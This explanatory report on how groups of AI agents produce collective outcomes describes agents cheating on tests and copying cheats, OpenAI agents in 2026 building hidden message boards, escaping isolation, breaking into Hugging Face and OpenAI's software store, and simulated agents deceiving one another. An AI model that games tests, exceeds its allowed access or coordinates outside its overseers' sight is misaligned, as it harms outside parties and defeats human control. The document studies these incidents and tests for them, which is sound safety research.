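| An honest agent's note in the shared file | 96% | 93% |
| A notice that the visible test was faulty | 95% | 81% |
| The same notice, with GPT-4.1 | 86% | 44% |
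| One honest warning in the team chat, with the cheat not marked as accepted | 76% | 15% |
| Two such warnings | 76% | 3% |
| Warnings from honest agents in the large networks, after three rounds | 30% | 12% |

A chat warning that named the faulty test and the rule had a large effect on cheating, while a note in the shared file had almost none. In a direct comparison, 82% of agents cheated after a warning when the file marked the cheat as accepted by the system, compared with 20% when the file did not show whether it had been accepted. If a team's honest members can speak only after an automatic check has approved the work, their warnings may therefore come too late.

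Vaid did not test whether deleting a rejected cheat from the file would stop others from copying it. That experiment would be valuable because deletion would remove the method as well as the permission. Starting a fresh conversation for each problem could also limit the damage, though agents would lose useful experience along with the bad example.

The most direct structural intervention is to change what the system accepts. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, because agents cannot write code to fit tests they cannot see. The experiments did not test this, and it would work only if the hidden tests were correct. Hidden tests with the same fault as the visible one would still reject every honest program. The system would also need to give agents credit for reporting a broken test, so that they could succeed without cheating.

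## The message boards built by OpenAI's agents in 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing cheated together on a much larger scale than in any of these experiments. OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a shared message board and sent over 70,000 messages and files. Nobody had designed the board or told the agents to use it. About 700 of the agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, where agents broke into production systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

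Two accounts appeared on 26 August. One, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), is a study of the agents' messages and reasoning for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The other is a technical report by OpenAI that drew partly on their work, so the two are not fully independent.

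### Notes in a shared store

OpenAI's agents ran in separate virtual computers, but they could all fetch software from one internal store. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent needed a file it could not reach. It guessed that another agent might have the file and left a note in the store asking for it. The next day, other agents began to find such notes and add their own.

OpenAI's staff came across the notes more than once. On 27 June, responders traced an alert to agents that were using the store as an improvised message board, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 4 July, the agents' traffic brought the store down. On 6 July, staff replaced it with a fresh copy, which erased the messages. They also blocked some of the routes that agents had misused. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not yet understand how significant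 the messages were. Testing resumed on 7 July.

By the next day, agents had started two new boards. Some were exchanging messages in one part of the store by 17:00 UTC. About five hours later, an agent that came to call itself PHASEONE10841 started the second board in another part, unaware of the first. It had concluded that its task was impossible, noticed other agents using the same store, and posted a request for ideas. Within three hours of that first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, and after six hours, 76 agents had posted 1,953. PHASEONE10841 did not realise that it had started the board, and reasoned that many agents must have discovered messaging at the same time.

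The practice therefore returned within two days of a complete erasure of the messages, as a robust process would. The erasure left in place a store that all the agents could access, tasks that some of them could not solve, and the models themselves.

### A check that did not exist

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test that asks them to break into a program by using one particular flaw. Some of its tasks are impossible because the flaw does not allow a break-in, which the test's designers did not intend. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one:

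(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never joined. Those that did were mostly stuck.

The agents circumvented the controls meant to isolate them and worked out how to produce correct answers without solving the tasks. They could have submitted these answers and passed, but they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that an automated scorer would check their logs and reject answers obtained this way. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI ran no such check.

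The mistake was hard to correct because an agent's run ended when it submitted its answer, so an agent that passed could not come back and tell the others. Newcomers read on the board that the scorer was strict, and hundreds of agents spent days looking for ways to deceive it.

That search led them to Hugging Face. On 9 July, the founder noticed a restricted dataset there that might hold useful information, and asked whether anyone could access it. About a day later, another agent found working credentials and shared them. Early on 11 July, the same agent gained access to files on Hugging Face's servers.

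### How quickly newcomers joined

By the afternoon of 11 July, most messages on the board concerned the attack. Over 90% of the 533 agents that had spent at least four hours on the board when the attack began quickly took part, though some may have done so only briefly. Agents that discovered the board during the attack joined almost at once.

Wijk and colleagues used an AI model to sort the reasons for joining that 100 agents gave in their reasoning during the hour when joining peaked. An agent could have several reasons.

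| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Credentials or computing resources to share | 66 |
| Exploration without a definite aim | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting part of their own task | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Only a quarter of the agents mentioned an assignment, and nearly all hoped to learn something that would help with their own task, though the investigators did not check these labels carefully. Agents could join the attack without a leader recruiting them, because those with the same problem could see hundreds of others working on a possible solution.

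Seeing others take part also seems to have weakened the agents' scruples. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This fits Vaid's results, but without random assignment the logs can't show how many agents would have misbehaved anyway. At least one agent judged the attack malicious and stayed out. Between three and six considered alerting a human, but none did.

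### Roles that passed between agents

Several episodes suggest that jobs and rules on the board could outlast the agents that first held or made them.

About ten hours after the main board opened, an agent arrived with the same task as the founder but a much larger computation budget left. Like the founder, it named itself PHASEONE, with a different ending. The founder sent it a file of notes, reasoning that the newcomer could "take over research". The newcomer, which called the founder its predecessor, divided the work into projects and assigned them to other agents. While active, it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that originated with it. The founder continued to contribute that day, so this was partly delegation and partly succession.

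A clearer case involved a small team in which only one agent, B, was allowed to change a shared file. The file disappeared and B did not respond. Another member, D, had a copy but hesitated to break the rule. D checked the record and found that a third agent in a similar situation had waited for a certain time and then restored the file. D announced a countdown, received no objection and put the file back. When B returned, it thanked D for taking over and held off making changes itself. The role continued in B's absence because D could follow a precedent for taking it over.

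Other rules worked less reliably. One agent asked the board for permission to email a dataset's owner. Another vetoed the plan as manipulation, and the first agent complied. But a different agent gave the others only about 40 seconds to object to a riskier proposal and went ahead when nobody answered. Agents also overwrote work that others had asked them to leave alone.

Agents invented personal mailboxes twice. On 9 July, one agent made a place for others to leave it messages, but nobody used it. About five hours later, a second agent had the same idea, apparently independently, because the main list had grown too long to read easily. Other agents copied the second mailbox, and by the end of 13 July over 19,000 messages had used mailboxes. The crowded board seems to have created the need for mailboxes, regardless of which agent acted first. However, both inventors may well have been copies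 of one model, which would make them likely to think of the same solution to the same problem.

Digital signatures, which let readers check that two messages came from the same sender, spread after an agent accidentally posted under another's name on 13 July. By the end of that day, at least 19 agents had published the keys needed to check their signatures, and the board held 429 signed messages. A later wave of agents rediscovered the board and adopted signing from the first wave, which is the best example of a convention passing to a new set of users. This happened after the period that Wijk and colleagues were allowed to investigate, so they did not trace how the later agents learned to sign messages or how many of the earlier agents were still running.

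### Why some agents gave up their own chances

Some of the group's experiments could crash an agent or make its task impossible to finish. The successor appointed recruiters to find volunteers, usually agents that had little budget left or considered themselves "poisoned". A poisoned agent had already seen an improperly obtained answer and believed the scorer would fail it for that, whatever it did next.

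A simple model shows why such agents were easier to persuade. Suppose an agent has a chance *p* of passing its task, and an experiment would destroy that chance but raise the chances of *n* other agents by *b* each. If the agent gives another's success a weight *w* compared with its own, it should volunteer when

*w* × *n* × *b* > *p*

If the experiment would raise 300 agents' chances of passing by one percentage point each, then *n* × *b* = 3. An agent with a 50% chance of passing should volunteer only if *w* is above 0.17. One that puts its own chance at 1% should volunteer if *w* is above about 0.003, so even slight concern for others is enough reason to volunteer when an agent thinks it is almost certain to fail its own task.

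The numbers are invented, but some agents reasoned in much this way. One that still had a very large budget first objected that it would forfeit its own chance. After others urged it on, it concluded: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another agreed to an experiment, then tried to postpone it by two hours. When a third agent reminded it of its promise and argued that the result would save hundreds, it seems to have given in, though the investigators could not confirm that it went through with the experiment. The agent that had first proposed another kind of risky experiment withdrew when its own turn came, having decided that the danger to its task outweighed the likely benefit.

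The feared check did not exist, so the poisoned agents were not bound to fail. Some of them probably gave up on tasks they could have passed.

Wijk and colleagues saw few explicit trades and no clear free-riding. This generosity may have come from training. OpenAI had trained the internal model behind most of the activity to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents through an official messaging tool. OpenAI believes the habit of collaborating carried over to channels that nobody had provided.

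### When the coordinators stopped

At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same time, including all eleven that the investigators' AI model had classed as the attack's main coordinators. Activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply. Wijk and colleagues don't know why the agents stopped, but suspect that some outside process ended their runs.

The attack's failure to recover after its coordinators stopped may have had several causes. Other agents may not have been able to fill the coordinators' roles easily, which would suggest that the particular agents mattered. Many ordinary participants also stopped at the same moment, so the group lost workers as well as leaders. The attack had also produced nothing useful about the scorer, and the founder's successor had apparently already lost interest after the agents it sent to look for a connection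 between Hugging Face and their own tests found none.

OpenAI's timeline shows the attack continuing, with agents still copying Hugging Face's source code at 00:50 on 13 July, over 23 hours after the coordinators had gone. Hugging Face locked the remaining agents out later that day. By then, an agent that was not one of the eleven had become an important coordinator of a renewed attempt to take control of OpenAI's software store, and agents gained administrator access to it.

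The board survived the attack but only partly recovered. It lost its leading members and its largest project. The remaining agents found another project and another coordinator within about a day, but there were fewer of them and they posted much less.

The board lasted until OpenAI's staff intervened. An alert on 19 July led them to stop the ExploitGym runs. The next day they disabled 311 sections of the store that agents had used for messages, and they later removed the store from the research environment. These steps removed the agents, the test and the channel at almost the same time, so the effects of each step cannot be separated.

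### Habit in the model or pressure from the setting

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on one internal model. Nearly all the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model that OpenAI was testing with some of its usual safeguards switched off. The incident therefore offers little evidence about what a more varied group of agents would have done.

Another difficulty is that OpenAI had trained the internal model while the earlier board existed. Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. In one of the training runs that contributed to the model, OpenAI found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. OpenAI believes that training reinforced the use of improvised channels.

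The fresh store of 6 July may thus have erased the old messages but not the agents' habit of writing them. If so, the two boards of 8 July are weak evidence that the setting produces boards whichever agents are in it, because both boards could come from a habit the agents already shared.

Other evidence suggests that the agents' setting contributed to the behavior. Agents with impossible tasks dominated the discussion, and OpenAI found that agents were more likely to take part when it let them reason for longer. OpenAI researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models involved had been improvising message boards since at least May. Agents from other companies have also improvised them, so no single company's training can explain all of these cases, although companies may train their models in similar ways.

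On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model, with different later training, found material that earlier agents had left in the store and used it to regain administrator access. This comes closest to a replacement test, because the new agents continued what the old ones had begun. But although they used the earlier agents' material, there is no sign that they took over a role or followed the earlier group's rules.

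Both explanations could be true. Training could have made agents quick to think of a message board, and impossible tasks could have given them a reason to build one. Researchers could test the explanations separately by giving the same tasks to a model trained before May, and by giving the internal model only tasks it could solve. Wijk and colleagues could not run the second experiment because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the internal model and would not let them query it.

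### A separate board on a public wiki

Agents had also built a message board on the open internet. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, which independent researchers published on collusion.wiki in September 2026, describes about 18,000 posts on a nearly abandoned German wiki for programmers. The posters identified themselves as OpenAI agents and, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026), used 3,700 different names.

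These agents had to look up answers to a series of questions, usually five. They had plenty of time for the first, but sometimes only about a minute for each of the others. An agent that had already seen a question could help later agents by leaving the answer on the wiki. This gave the board its own feedback loop, since every saved answer gave agents more reason to visit.

The first post appeared on 24 May. The software developer Simon Willison counts about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June. A volunteer moderator deleted many of the pages. On 19 June, an agent noticed that the deletions were in alphabetical order, and made a backup page whose name began with ZZZ so that it would last longer.

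The agents kept editing the wiki after the deletions. On 21 June, internet addresses linked to OpenAI visited it for the first time, and the next day the agents' edits stopped, apart from a brief return on 1 and 2 July. The researchers infer that OpenAI discovered the board and intervened, which is plausible but unconfirmed. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI shut down the agents, blocked their access to the site or reached the end of a test.

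The researchers believe this group was distinct from the one that attacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI has also called the two cases unrelated. Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026) reports that the company accepted that its agents had turned wiki sites into message boards. OpenAI considered this an instance of misalignment similar to ones it had already disclosed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. Agents had also reached at least a dozen more sites, according to Nolan's *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (2026).

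It is unclear who at OpenAI knew about the wiki, and when. Seetharaman and Satter cite people who said that company officials had learned of it some weeks before their story, *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, appeared on 4 September. If the visits of 21 June came from employees looking into the agents' posts, they knew about it more than two weeks before the July boards began. In that case, an earlier, wider response might have prevented the attack.

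### Six days at OpenAI

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. OpenAI set the dates they could investigate and agreed with them on seven questions. Their scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, the notes from May, and the later break-ins to OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could also remove confidential details from their report, though they state that the report notes any other removals important to their conclusions.

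Three investigators had six days to study about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. This was too much for them to read, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the incident. The model made mistakes that they sometimes noticed only much later, and it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying. They warn that it may have made the agents look more impressive and better coordinated than they were.

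This warning matters most for the stories about handovers, precedents and sacrifices, which are single episodes that an AI model helped to select and summarise. The figures on the board's size are more reliable. The investigators could link 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to an agent in their records.

Critics blamed OpenAI's terms more than they blamed the investigators. Nolan (2026) quotes several of them in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, compared the work to investigating a plane crash after someone has destroyed the wreckage. Greg Casar, a member of the US Congress, told OpenAI he was deeply concerned about the investigation's limited scope. David Krueger, who researches AI safety at the University of Montreal, argued that groups such as METR have a reason not to press too hard because they depend on AI companies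 for future access.

The investigators' own account partly supports Krueger. They write that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. But they stand by their findings and credit OpenAI with giving them much more data when they pointed out gaps. The records they relied on covered only about 30% of the relevant activity for the second draft and more than 90% for the final one.

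### A swarm or a tribe

Commentators disagree about what kind of group the agents formed. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge academic whom Seetharaman and Satter quote on the wiki case, thinks the greatest danger may come from "vast colluding swarms of semi-intelligent AI". Morris (2026), in *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students*, objects to the word "swarm". In a swarm, such as a flock of birds, each member reacts only to its neighbours. Morris argues that the agents on the July board formed a tribe, with shared norms, sacrifices for the group and institutions that preserved its past.

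The board supports Morris in one respect. Its members could all read the same record, and D settled a question of ownership by looking up what another agent had done, which no bird in a flock does. Morris also argues that a few compromised members can lead a whole swarm astray. The agents developed some protection against this when they began to sign messages, but at least one acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

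But the comparison with a tribe can be misleading. People developed such institutions over many generations, whereas these agents had learned about vetoes, deadlines and signatures from human writing. Many agents ignored the rules when it suited them. Most of those that joined the attack were also looking for help with their own tasks, which requires much less loyalty than the word "tribe" suggests.

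OpenAI's less dramatic explanation is a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages that drew other agents away from their goals. This accounts well for how the board began, but less well for why it kept producing new rules and coordinators, which Morris's reading is meant to explain.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's remedies include both kinds of intervention.

| Agent-level | Structural |
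|---|---|
| Stop training and running the internal model and models derived from it | Remove the shared software store from the research environment |
| Train models more heavily against cheating and unauthorised access | Block ExploitGym |
| Train agents to resist harmful messages from unverified sources | Add independent layers of isolation around high-risk tests |
| Set thresholds for intervening when a model misbehaves in training | Set rules for escalating unauthorised coordination between agents |

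The agent-level measures are most useful if the habit comes from the models' weights, and less useful if any persistent model given an impossible task would look for help. The structural measures work in either case, but only on the channels they cover. After OpenAI closed some routes on 6 July, agents found others within two days.

In early tests, models' tendency to attack systems during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they worked with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its public products. OpenAI did not report whether a group of agents with this setup would still form a message board.

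OpenAI also expanded its automatic monitoring of agents' reasoning. Staff are supposed to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The company says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. An alert helps only if people act on it, and in June the staff on call knew about a message board but let the test continue. Monitoring also depends on reasoning that people or other programs can follow. According to Nolan, OpenAI's tests found that the reasoning of its newer model Astra revealed substantially less about possible misbehaviour.

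The plan does not fully address how the incident began, because none of the listed changes gives an agent credit for reporting that a task is impossible and stopping. Vaid's experiments gave no such credit either.

OpenAI argues in its report that communication between agents is not inherently a problem, and that its models work faster when they can divide tasks and exchange results through the official tool. Anthropic's groups of agents made similar use of a shared forum when they searched for security flaws. Even the July board carried a few useful objections, such as the veto that stopped an agent from emailing a stranger. OpenAI allows the channels it provides and discourages others. Withholding the official tool would not be enough to stop agents from communicating, because in training they sometimes improvised channels when it was switched off.

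## What the cases share, where they differ, and how to test for it

In all seven cases, a group produces a result that no single agent has to intend. The cases differ in what sustains the result and in how well anyone has tested whether the particular agents matter. Each answer in the table begins with its source: an experiment, records of real events, or a scenario.

| Case | What keeps it going | What happens when the agents change | What stopped or redirected it |
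|---|---|---|---|
| Production Web | Scenario: firms that automate less fall behind | Scenario: the story ends the same way with different firms and programs | Scenario: nothing, once the factories are well defended |
| Gradual disempowerment | Scenario: institutions that need people less also serve them less | Scenario: new ministers and executives face the same pressures | Scenario: nothing so far, only proposals such as taxing income from AI |
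| Flash Crash | Records: falling prices drove buyers away | Records: other traders took over part of the fast traders' role | Records: a five-second pause in trading |
| Pricing programs | Experiment: rivals punish price cuts | Experiment: collusion weakens with new partners until they relearn it, and language models differ widely | Experiment: removing the programs' memory of past prices |
| Conventions | Experiment: a choice pays better when more agents make it | Experiment: copies are interchangeable, but another model may give up the convention far more easily | Experiment: a committed minority or, for one model, a majority |
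| Spreading cheating | Experiment: agents copy work that passed | Experiment: some models copy most cheats and others almost none | Experiment: early warnings, or enough honest work that passes |
| OpenAI's message boards | Records: agents left messages that later agents used | Records: newcomers joined quickly, but most ran on one model | Records: OpenAI stopped the test and removed the channels |

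The two scenarios describe the worst outcomes and have the least evidence. Both assume that the agents are interchangeable, but when the experiments tested this, the choice of model usually changed the result. People also changed many of the outcomes without changing the agents, for example by pausing a market or hiding past prices. The evidence therefore gives more support to Critch's claim that structure matters than to the claim that particular agents don't.

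### Five kinds of feedback

Selection drives the Production Web, where firms that depart from the pattern shrink or disappear. Selection also contributes to gradual disempowerment. Punishment sustains high prices among Calvano's Q-learning programs.

Imitation spreads both conventions and cheating, but for different reasons. An agent in the naming game gains by matching its partner, while an agent that copies a cheat gains even if nobody else cheats. A single agent on a cheating team therefore loses nothing by switching to honest work, provided that honest work can pass.

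The Flash Crash happened because traders reacted quickly to one another. This feedback pushed the market further from its usual course, whereas Critch's control loops bring a process back to its course. That may be why such a short pause was enough to end the fall.

On the message boards, shared memory let the process outlast its members, and imitation probably helped to draw agents into the attack.

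### How to run a replacement test

Suppose a company wants to use a replacement test to find out why its teams of programming agents cheat. It first decides what to measure and what setting to use for every team, including the tasks, instructions, tools, scoring and who can read whose work. Then it runs 100 teams of model A and 100 teams of model B. It needs many runs because the same agents in the same setting don't always produce the same result. A difference between the models means little unless it is larger than what chance would produce between two batches of the same model.

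The company then keeps the same models and changes one feature of the setting instead. These invented numbers show how many teams out of 100 cheat when the system accepts work that passes visible tests, and how many cheat when it uses hidden tests.

| | Visible tests | Hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 30 |
| Model B | 70 | 20 |

The average effect of each change is

- agents: (80 + 30) ÷ 2 − (70 + 20) ÷ 2 = 10 teams
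- setting: (80 + 70) ÷ 2 − (30 + 20) ÷ 2 = 50 teams

Cheating here depends much more on the tests than on which of these two models does the work. But the company has learned nothing about model C. A process that is agent-agnostic across the models tested can still fail with the next one.

Researchers can also restart with new agents to test whether the setting produces the process, or replace members while the group is running to test whether the process survives turnover. In Cahyono's experiment, two of the three models resumed colluding more often when one veteran stayed than when all the agents were new.

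### Five agents and a lake

GovSim, the simulation in *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024), comes close to a replacement test. Five copies of a language model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, the agents privately choose how much to catch, then see one another's catches and talk. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it never recovers.

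The agents can each catch 10 tons a month forever, because the 50 tons they leave will double to 100. If each tries to catch 12, the stock falls to 80 tons after one month and 40 after two, and in the third month there is not enough for everyone.

Across the lake and two similar scenarios, GPT-4o groups lasted the intended 12 months in 53% of runs, Claude 3 Opus groups in 47% and GPT-4-turbo groups in 40%. Groups of eight other models never did. These models are now old, but the result is still evidence against agent-agnosticism, since all the groups faced the same temptation to overfish.

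The setting mattered too. Agents that could not talk overused the resource by about 22% more than agents that could. When Piatti and colleagues added a sentence to each agent's memory about what would happen if everyone took more than a sustainable amount, groups lasted four months longer on average.

*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the fishing experiment with some newer models, two of which allow a two-by-two comparison.

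| Months survived, out of 12 | Without the added sentence | With the added sentence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 1 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 12 | 12 |

The effect of the sentence depended on the model, so the average effect of each, 5.5 months, is misleading. The sentence added 11 months for GPT-4o-mini but none for DeepSeek-V3, which was already doing as well as it could, or for Llama 2 7B, which lasted one month either way. A change to the setting can therefore fail because the agents don't need it or because they can't use it.

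Curvo and colleagues then mixed the two models without using the added sentence.

| DeepSeek-V3 agents | GPT-4o-mini agents | Average months survived |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 12.0 |
| 4 | 1 | 12.0 |
| 3 | 2 | 6.3 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 4 | 1.3 |
| 0 | 5 | 1.0 |

Replacing one agent in a DeepSeek-V3 group did not reduce the group's survival, because the DeepSeek agents persuaded the newcomer to catch less. Replacing three ruined the group, often before the first conversation could help. In a group of five GPT-4-turbo agents, however, replacing just one with GPT-4o-mini cut survival to 3.7 months. The all-DeepSeek-V3 and all-GPT-4-turbo groups had seemed equally successful, and only partial replacement showed that the GPT-4-turbo group was more fragile. The study ran each combination only a few times, so the exact averages are uncertain.

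### Agents that write their own laws

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, a successor to GovSim, Rehm (2026) let five agents write laws as short computer programs, vote on them and live under them. The study also used a different set of eight models. When fish were plentiful, letting agents make laws raised the share of groups that lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving from 52.5% to 75%, but this gain was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests. When the lake could not feed all five agents, almost every group failed with or without laws.

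Letting the agents reason at greater length also raised success under this severe shortage from 2.5% to 27.5%, and giving the group a reserve of 100 units instead raised it by the same amount. All 11 groups that succeeded through longer reasoning had expelled members, while 10 of the 11 that succeeded with a reserve kept all five. A replacement test that recorded only the success rate would not have shown this difference.

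The agents' votes also depended on how the ballot presented a law. The same law to remove a member passed 8% of the time when a preview named the agent who would be removed immediately, and 55% of the time when the removal would happen later. Someone who tested only one ballot could easily mistake its effect for a fixed trait of the models.

More capable agents do not always manage a shared resource better. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) used games about contributing to a common fund and found that traditional language models cooperated about as well as people, while models trained to reason often failed to keep cooperation going. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites similar work in which capable models failed even when they would have lost nothing by coordinating.

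### Five simulated towns

Emergence AI, a company that develops agent systems, compared models over a longer period. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) put ten agents in each of five simulated towns for 15 days. The agents could work, trade, vote on laws and break them. They died if they ran out of energy or if the others voted to remove them. The towns had the same roles, rules and starting resources. Four towns each ran on a different model, and the fifth mixed all four. The table counts punches, thefts and arson as violations.

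| Model | Survivors in its own town | Violations per 100 actions in its own town | Violations per 100 actions in the mixed town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 0.0 | 0.04 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 10 | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 of 10 | 4.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 10 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Three agents survived in the mixed town. The single-model towns are strong evidence that the choice of agents can decide whether a society lasts, because the towns were designed to differ only in their agents. Grok's town collapsed within four days amid violence, while GPT-5-mini's agents broke few rules but never voted or coordinated enough to stay alive.

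The mixed town complicates this. Grok agents broke the rules about a tenth as often there as they did among other Groks. Their companions may have restrained them, but the all-Grok figure covers four days at most, and behaviour might have changed later. Gemini agents behaved much the same in both towns, and two of them committed 216 of the mixed town's 237 violations. A third Gemini agent broke the rules in only 0.6% of its actions, compared with 7.8% for the worst offender, so the same model can behave very differently within one town.

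The result also depends on what one counts. Claude's town had no violations but the most confirmed deception. In 18 cases, agents asked others for credits while claiming to have none, although the town's accounts showed they had some. Akkil and colleagues report one representative run for each town. They say repeated runs ended in broadly the same way, but they make no causal claims about the models. All the models were cheaper versions, not their makers' best.

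### When success decides which agents remain

A replacement test can miss selection if the experimenter keeps the population fixed. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) show why this matters in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. They asked three models to write strategies for simple games, with instructions to favour either the group or themselves. In one game, each player could keep one unit or contribute it to a fund that doubled all contributions and shared them equally among all players. In a group of *n* players, a contributor gets back 2 ÷ *n* units from its own contribution, or 0.5 in a group of four and about 0.03 in a group of 64.

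The models differed when each played only against its own strategies. Groups of selfish Gemini strategies still did fairly well in the contribution game, while selfish GPT strategies did almost as badly as possible. In an ordinary replacement test, the choice of model would appear to matter a great deal.

The researchers then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and instructions of anyone who earned more. The table shows how much of the possible benefit the groups achieved by the end, from 0% (the worst possible result) to 100% (the best).

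| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Contributing to a shared fund | 65% | 4% |
| Contributing enough to prevent a disaster | 57% | 23% |
| Preserving a shared resource | 91% | 15% |

In groups of 64, selfish strategies made up at least 81% of the final population in every game. GPT's selfish strategies were the most common in two games and Claude's in the third. The winning model changed between games but the outcome was still poor, which is the pattern Critch describes. The models were following their users' instructions, so making them more obedient would not have helped.

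Willis and colleagues wrote the simulation's rule for copying success, but real users may stay with a familiar product or care about more than earnings. The experiment shows that selection can overcome differences between agents, but not how strong selection is in a real market. A useful test would let users switch models during the experiment and compare the results with those of a fixed population.

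### Why another copy proves little

In a monoculture, replacing one agent with another copy changes little. Suppose an agent makes a dangerous mistake in 5% of situations. If ten agents fail independently, the chance that all ten fail together is 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion. If all ten are copies that fail in the same situations, the chance is still 5%. Swapping one copy for another changes neither figure.

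Replacing an agent with a copy of the same model can show that a process survives the loss of that agent's memory or position, but not that it would survive a change of model. This limits the evidence from OpenAI's message boards, where nearly all the attackers ran on one model. Even switching to another company's model may be too weak a test, because companies can train their models on similar text and tasks.

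Copies can also prevent a group from succeeding. In one guessing game, ten agents each choose a number, and the total must match a hidden target. They can't communicate, and after each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. Suppose the target is 250 and ten copies each guess 20, for a total of 200. They all hear "too low" and add 10, which brings the total to 300. They then hear "too high", subtract 10 and return to 200. If just five had added 10 in the first round, the total would have been 250.

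### Coordination that no single agent reveals

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, used this game to look for coordination that is visible only in the group as a whole. The method uses mutual information, written *I*(*A*; *B*), which measures in bits how much knowing *A* reduces uncertainty about *B*. One of Riedl's measures is

*S* = *I*(*V*ₜ; *V*ₜ₊₁) − Σₖ *I*(*X*ₖₜ; *V*ₜ₊₁)

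*V*ₜ is the group's result in the current round, *V*ₜ₊₁ is its result in the next, and *X*ₖₜ is agent *k*'s action in the current round. The first term measures how well the group's current result predicts its next one. The sum adds up how well each agent's current action alone predicts the group's next result. If *S* is above zero, the group's current result contains information about its next result that the agents' actions, taken individually, don't provide.

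In one example, many pairs of agents choose 0 or 1 at random in each round. Half of the pairs always match and half always differ. Knowing whether a pair matches now lets us predict with certainty whether it will match in the next round, which is 1 bit of information. Either agent's number alone gives no information about this, so *S* is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1.

In another example, both agents in each pair repeat the same number forever, 0 in half of the pairs and 1 in the other half. The pair's total predicts its next total perfectly, but so does either agent's number alone. *S* is then 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, although the agents act in perfect unison. The measure can miss coordination among identical agents, which is one reason Riedl also used several others.

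To rule out chance, Riedl compared the real scores with scores from scrambled data, for example after shifting some agents' guesses in time. The experiment covered 600 groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents. Some received plain instructions, some also received invented personalities, and some were also told to think about what the others might do. All three conditions showed signs of coordination when Riedl pooled the groups. But only about 3.5% of groups individually passed the usual 5% significance threshold on the main measure, which is no more than chance would produce. An operator could not rely on this measure to judge a single team.

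Thinking about one another made the agents' roles more distinct and their groups more predictable, but did not significantly raise the overall success rate. Groups did better when their members pursued the same goal and made different contributions. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) argues that researchers should use tests like Riedl's before claiming that a team is more than the sum of its parts. Such a test can detect coordination without messages, but it doesn't show whether the coordination is harmful or would survive a change of agents.

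### From one agent's choices to the group

Sometimes researchers can predict a group's behaviour by questioning one agent many times. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, studied when agents share a post that others have already shared. They asked a small model, Mistral 7B, to decide again each time another of its contacts shared the post. If the chances of sharing are 10%, 20% and 30% after the first, second and third contact, the chance that the agent has shared by then is

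1 − (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7) ≈ 50%

With such measurements, the researchers closely predicted how far posts would spread among 1,000 agents, including most of the sudden jumps. But the measurements had to take into account how many contacts an agent had, or the predictions could be badly wrong. An agent almost never shared a post when 2 of its 10 contacts had done so, but when 20 of 100 had, the probability was between 20% and 94%, depending on the post.

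This reduces the work in part of a replacement test, since researchers can calculate the effect of a new network without running every agent again. They would still have to measure each new model. The agents also had no memory and saw only the post and the number of contacts who had shared it, so predicting what happens on an OpenAI-style message board would be much harder.

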